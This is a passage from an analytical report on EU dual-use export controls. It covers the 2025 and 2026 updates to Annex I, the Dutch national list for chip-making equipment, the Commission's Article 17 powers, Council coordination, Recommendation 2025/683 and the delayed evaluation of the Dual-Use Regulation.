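- scanning electron microscope equipment, which can be used to inspect features too small for ordinary microscopes

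The update also added certain field-programmable logic devices (chips whose circuits customers can configure after buying them) and 3D printers for metals. The same act included changes the regimes had agreed in 2024, so not every change came through the new route.

Hogan Lovells reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the current trade commissioner, told the Commission's Export Control Forum that the changes marked a significant shift away from relying on international consensus. This is accurate for quantum computers but exaggerated for the rest of Annex I, most of which still comes from the regimes.

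### The 2026 update

The Commission used the same route again a year later. The Council's working party on dual-use goods had the draft on its agenda for 27 January and 21 April 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's register entry, *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026). The update, which the Commission announced on 14 September, again combined regime decisions with additional commitments that member states had accepted within Wassenaar, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

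AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from an export control software vendor, gives the update's number as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288. The Official Journal published the update on 19 November, and it took effect the next day.

In the new act, the Commission added chip-making equipment to the 500 series under 3B501. The equipment is used for developing and inspecting EUV masks, cleaning single wafers, and depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used in chip wiring. Under 3A501, the Commission extended the controls on integrated circuits and added semiconductor power switches and a type of rotary encoder, a sensor that measures the angle of a turning shaft.

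The update also covers some advanced computing chips with one or more digital processing units. These could include the processors used to train and run AI models, but whether a particular chip needs a licence depends on the technical thresholds.

Annex I now also includes 3D-printing equipment for explosives and propellants, which Wassenaar members had long discussed without result. Published summaries of the update do not identify this item's origin separately, so it is unclear whether Wassenaar members finally agreed on it or EU governments added it without an agreement.

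### What moved from the Dutch list

The Dutch government changed its own rules soon after the 2025 update. The *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), published in the Staatscourant, the official gazette, withdrew the supplementary list the government had adopted in October 2024. It kept the regulation on chip-making equipment but gave it a new annex. Both changes applied retroactively from 15 November, the day the EU controls took effect.

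The withdrawn list, the Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), included 3D printers for metal parts. The division is less clear for chip-making equipment.

| Item | Dutch control since | Added to Annex I | On the Dutch list in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal 3D printers | 2024 | Some in 2025 | No |
| Lithography equipment | 2023 | Some in 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
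| Deposition equipment | 2023 | Some in 2025 and 2026 | Yes |
| EUV pellicles | 2023 | 2025 | Not named separately |
| Measuring and inspection equipment | 2025 | Some in 2025 and 2026 | Yes |

Lithography and deposition equipment appear on both the EU and Dutch lists. Article 9 allows national controls only on items outside Annex I, so the machines still on the Dutch list must differ from the EU-listed ones in their technical specifications. Exporters cannot tell from the headings alone which law applies, so they have to compare the exact parameters. The July Compilation predates the 2026 update, which may have made further Dutch entries redundant.

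When an item moves to Annex I, Dutch officials still decide on ASML's licences for it. The main difference is that the other 26 member states must also require a licence for the item, and that the Dutch government can no longer end the control by itself.

Hogan Lovells expected member states to amend or repeal national rules that overlapped with Annex I, but some have been slower to do so or have chosen to keep wider controls. Spain's entry in the July 2026 Compilation still included quantum computers eight months after the EU control took effect. The entry may cover machines below the EU threshold, or it may be out of date.

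### What the Commission still cannot do

The 2025 update gave the Commission a new use for Article 17. The Commission decides when to adopt a delegated act and drafts the text, but it cannot choose the items. If it concluded that a new kind of AI chip posed a security risk, it could not list the chip by delegated act until member states had accepted a commitment to control it. Some coverage nevertheless made the update sound like a transfer of power. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes the Commission as centralising competences so that individual member states no longer face foreign pressure alone.

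Any one government can also block such a commitment. Article 17(1) refers to "Member States" without expressly requiring all of them, but the Commission relied on acceptance by all 27 in 2025, and the Dutch government had assumed in 2024 that all 27 would have to accept. A country that wants to keep a technology off the list therefore has to persuade only one EU government to refuse. The Commission criticised the same weakness in Wassenaar, although 27 EU governments are more likely to agree with one another than with Russia.

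If 26 governments want to control an item and one refuses, the 26 can still add it to their national lists, but gaps between those lists would remain. The Commission could also propose an amending law, which a qualified majority could pass, but the Council has called that route unsuitable for temporary additions.

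## Coordination between governments and the review of the law

In practice, the Commission can add an item to Annex I through Article 17 only when all 27 governments have agreed to control it. The Commission made three other proposals to bring the governments closer together: a forum for senior officials, early notice of national control lists, and an early review of the Dual-Use Regulation. The forum became a series of Council meetings, the notice is voluntary, and the review began in 2026, close to the date the regulation had already set.

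### A forum inside the Council

The European Commission wanted a forum to discuss export controls with the member states "at the appropriate senior level". Officials would work towards common EU positions, consider how controls affect the single market and prepare action abroad. The White Paper left open who would chair the forum and how often it would meet.

The choice of chair mattered because two bodies already dealt with the subject. The Commission chairs the Dual-Use Coordination Group of national experts. The member state that holds the Council's six-month presidency chairs the Council's Working Party on Dual-Use Goods, which prepares ministers' decisions and gives policy guidance.

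The Dutch government saw clear potential in a forum because it found that the working party's discussions were mostly technical and left out geopolitics. But it wanted the Council, not the Commission, to lead it. It also wanted governments to agree first on how the forum would relate to the working party, whose mandate already covered policy debates.

In May 2024, ministers declined to create a new forum. The Council of the EU recalled that the working party was its forum for export control policy, and encouraged each presidency to hold periodic high-level meetings of the group in a secure and confidential format. The working party would report to ambassadors and ministers where appropriate.

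According to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025) for 17 December 2024, all the governments agreed that export control policy belonged in the working party. They disagreed about whether the Council also needed a separate group for economic security as a whole, which some thought would overstretch smaller administrations. Several proposed one high-level meeting per presidency, following a precedent Belgium set in the first half of 2024.

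Governments were also willing to invite companies and academics when useful. Most of those who commented regretted that the Commission had suspended its annual Export Control Forum, where it met exporters. The Commission has evidently revived it since, because its trade commissioner spoke there about the 2025 update of Annex I.

The Council held two high-level meetings in 2025. Poland scheduled the first for the afternoon of 24 April (Council of the EU, *Meeting of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods*, 2025). In a discussion paper, *Evolution of the dual-use export controls* (Council of the EU, 2025), the Polish presidency asked whether EU policy was still adequate, what the coming evaluation should cover and whether senior officials should keep meeting.

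Denmark scheduled the second high-level meeting for 13 November. The Council of the EU's agenda, *Meeting of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025), included an item on the future of dual-use export controls in the EU. The Danish presidency wrote up the results in the Council of the EU's *Presidency paper on the Key takeaways from the High-Level Meeting* (2025) and revised the paper later in December. The Council restricts access to the revised version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the officials agreed on anything.

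The practice of holding one high-level meeting per presidency then seems to have lapsed. The Council's notices for the working party's meetings on 27 January, 11 March, 21 April, 29 May and 24 June 2026 each list a single date and starting time, whereas the 2025 notices listed separate times for the high-level session. Cyprus, which held the presidency in those months, may have brought senior officials together in some other way.

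It is hard to say what the meetings have achieved. In December 2024, the topic governments most often named for senior officials was current problems such as deadlocks. A month after the April 2025 meeting, all 27 governments confirmed their commitments to control the new items in Annex I. The April meeting may have helped, but the working party had been negotiating over those items since at least the previous autumn and had already agreed that they were urgent.

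### What the Recommendation asks of governments

The Commission promised a Recommendation on national control lists before the end of its term. An EU Recommendation is not binding, so governments could ignore it, but they still insisted on helping to write it. They could cite Article 26(1) of the Dual-Use Regulation, which gives the task of issuing recommendations to the Commission and the Council together. The Dutch government pointed this out in its assessment of the White Paper.

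In their May 2024 conclusions, ministers also required that the text's recommendations not impair a member state's ability to respond to its own security problems, and that they take into account the administrative burden and differences between legal systems.

National experts and the Commission finalised a draft on 6 November 2024. The draft was still in the Commission's internal procedures when the Commission's term ended on 30 November, and it remained there in mid-January. Foreign ministers approved the annex, which contains the mechanism, on 14 April 2025. Two days later the Commission announced Recommendation (EU) 2025/683 in *EU bolsters economic security with Recommendation on export controls* (2025).

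Suppose that Finland wants to control a new type of chip. Under the Council of the EU's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025), it should take these steps:

1. Tell the other governments and the Commission which risk it has identified and which controls it is considering, if possible with their scope and their effect on EU companies.
2. Design the list together with any government that sees a similar risk and intends to control similar items.
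3. Share a written draft before adopting the list, and consider any comments.
4. Aim to adopt and notify the list at the same time as the governments it has worked with.
5. Exchange information afterwards on how the control works, including where another state applies it under Article 10.

Under the annex, list entries should also have their own codes and, where appropriate, rest on a national risk assessment and objective technical parameters, like those of the export control regimes. A list in this form is easier for another member state to copy. Lithuania's list of goods leaving by road, which uses customs codes, would not fit this model well.

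The phrase "on a voluntary basis" occurs eight times in the annex's fifteen points. There is no minimum period between sharing a draft list and adopting it, so a government could circulate its list a day before it became law. The working party may discuss a particular draft only if the government planning the list asks it to.

| | White Paper, January 2024 | Recommendation, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
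| Notice | Governments notify any new list before adopting it | Governments share risks, plans and a draft voluntarily |
| Comments by other member states | If the list is likely to affect their public security | On any relevant point |
| Role of the Commission | Comments, or an opinion if the list affects several states' security or the Union's interest | Comments only |
| Effect of comments | Authorities can take wider risks and impacts into account | The government "should consider" them |

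The Commission's main loss was the opinion. In it, the Commission would have judged the Union's interest by weighing all the interests at stake, including those of suppliers and customers elsewhere in the EU. For a Dutch control on lithography machines, these might have included the interests of the German company that makes the lenses. An opinion would not have bound the Dutch government either, but other governments and companies could have cited it as a formal statement. The Commission can still make the same points in a comment, though probably a confidential one.

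Governments were sharing some plans before the Recommendation. In December 2024 one government told the working party about forthcoming national controls based on proposals that Wassenaar had failed to adopt in 2023. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025) for the meeting of 15 January 2025 mentions further news about controls on chip-making equipment. At the same meeting the Commission reported as a success that one member state had applied Article 10, a modest result fifteen months after the first Compilation.

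There is less evidence from after April 2025. The Commission has not reported how often governments use its secure network to exchange this information. There seems to be no public example of a government changing a draft list after receiving comments, but the exchanges are confidential, so a government may have done so without outsiders knowing.

### The review that was to come early

Article 26(4) of the regulation requires the Commission to evaluate it and report the main findings between September 2026 and September 2028. In the White Paper, the Commission moved the evaluation to the first quarter of 2025, citing how quickly events had moved since 2021. It planned a comprehensive study in 2024 to support the evaluation and intended to draw on separate assessments of critical technologies.

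Governments were unenthusiastic about an early evaluation. The Dutch government would support one only if it did not delay work on applying the existing rules and was limited to the shortcomings identified in the White Paper. The Council merely took note of the proposal. Ministers wanted to apply the regulation first, since some of its instruments were still untested, and asked for a say in the study's terms of reference.

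In its paper for the April 2025 meeting, the Polish presidency quoted the Council as considering the early date "with interest". The phrase is not in the approved conclusions and may come from an earlier draft.

There was a good case for delaying the evaluation, because the first Compilation dated only from October 2023 and little experience of Articles 9 and 10 would have been available to assess in early 2025. But delay also suited governments that did not want a new law, because an evaluation is normally the Commission's first step towards proposing one.

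In April 2025, after the first quarter had ended, the Polish presidency still described the evaluation as upcoming. The Commission announced the launch of the evaluation only on 25 June 2026, in *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). It described the evaluation "as foreseen in Article 26(4)", which sets the regulation's own timetable.

On the same day, the European Commission wrote in its annual report on the regulation that it had been "actively moving forward" on all four White Paper proposals, including the early evaluation. This overstated its progress on the evaluation, which was by then more than a year behind the date set in the White Paper. The report's account of policy work in 2024 does not mention the study planned for that year, and it is unclear whether the Commission ever ordered it.

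The public consultation ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. The European Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* had one questionnaire for the general public and civil society, and targeted surveys for business and for researchers. The Commission said the regulation aims to prevent dangerous exports, protect human rights, reduce paperwork, improve transparency and support legitimate trade. The evaluation covers the whole law, including the rules on cyber-surveillance, so it is much broader than the Dutch government wanted.

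The Commission also needs better evidence than it had in 2024, when its three-month consultation on the White Paper drew 23 replies. Its annual report helps with the scale of the system:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of authorised dual-use trade | €71 billion | €77.6 billion |
| Reported infringements | 192 | 270 |
| Penalties and fines | 122 | 144 |

Member states refused 487 transactions in 2024, worth €0.2 billion. These figures cannot show whether member states apply controls uniformly, which was the White Paper's main concern. The rise in infringements could reflect more violations or better detection. Global licences, which can cover several items and destinations, made up 47% of the authorised value, and the Commission cannot break them down precisely by item or destination. The evaluators would have to compare how different authorities treat the same product to find out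 whether exporters seek out lenient member states.

### Who should decide on new controls

The argument about timing reflects a disagreement over whether the EU needs new powers at all. The Commission argued that the faster procedure for common controls it suggested in the White Paper would let the EU react sooner to risks from emerging technologies, respond jointly when other countries ask for new controls, and base controls on a common assessment that takes account of supply chains across the EU.

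In January 2025 the US government exempted 18 close allies, including ten EU member states, from its restrictions on AI chips, but left the other 17 member states needing licences. The Commission told the working party that this was partly linked to the EU's fragmented export control system. That was partly a guess, because the US government had not explained its criteria when the Commission asked. All 27 member states already applied the same control list, Annex I, so a faster way of amending it might not have changed the US decision. The US government dropped the rule in May 2025.

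The Dutch government argued that coordination depends entirely on the member states' own commitment, with the Commission in a supporting role to keep the process efficient. It said governments can already do more together than Articles 9 and 10 require, without a new law. The 2025 additions to Annex I partly support this view, because governments agreed to them under the existing rules, though not until 16 months after the White Paper.

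Other governments share the Dutch caution. When the Polish presidency proposed more focused exchanges on national export control policies in January 2025, some governments had reservations about any further convergence, which they regarded as a matter of foreign policy and national prerogative. The Commission replied that many export control measures would benefit from a common approach.

The answer also depends on what export controls are for. In its April 2025 paper, the Polish presidency contrasted the EU system, which focuses on preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction, with American and Chinese controls that also protect technological and economic advantages. It asked governments whether EU controls should pursue aims beyond peace and security. Such aims would make the controls harder to defend as a question of national security, and the EU's exclusive power over trade would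 matter more. This is awkward for the Dutch government, which in 2023 gave preserving the country's technological lead as one reason for its own controls.

Bora and Rueda (2025), writing for a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, blame resistance from larger member states for the lack of a common policy. They report that France and Germany prefer ad hoc cooperation, and quote the two countries' defence ministers as saying that the Commission "has no role to play" in export controls. But the quotation follows an example about a joint fighter aircraft, so the ministers may have meant arms exports, which the Dual-Use Regulation does not cover.

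The public record gives little other support for singling out the larger states. The Council's minutes do not name the governments that had reservations, and the best-documented objections come from the Netherlands, a medium-sized country. Bora and Rueda also point to the unanimity rule in EU foreign policy as an obstacle. That rule does not apply to amending the Dual-Use Regulation, so governments opposed to a transfer of powers would need enough allies to block a qualified majority in the Council.

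The Commission has been careful not to force a decision on the issue. In its *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts*, dated 24 July 2026, it asked to keep its existing powers under Article 17 for another five years, but did not ask for broader ones. The regulation required the report by December 2025, but the Commission sent it less than seven weeks before the first five-year period ended.
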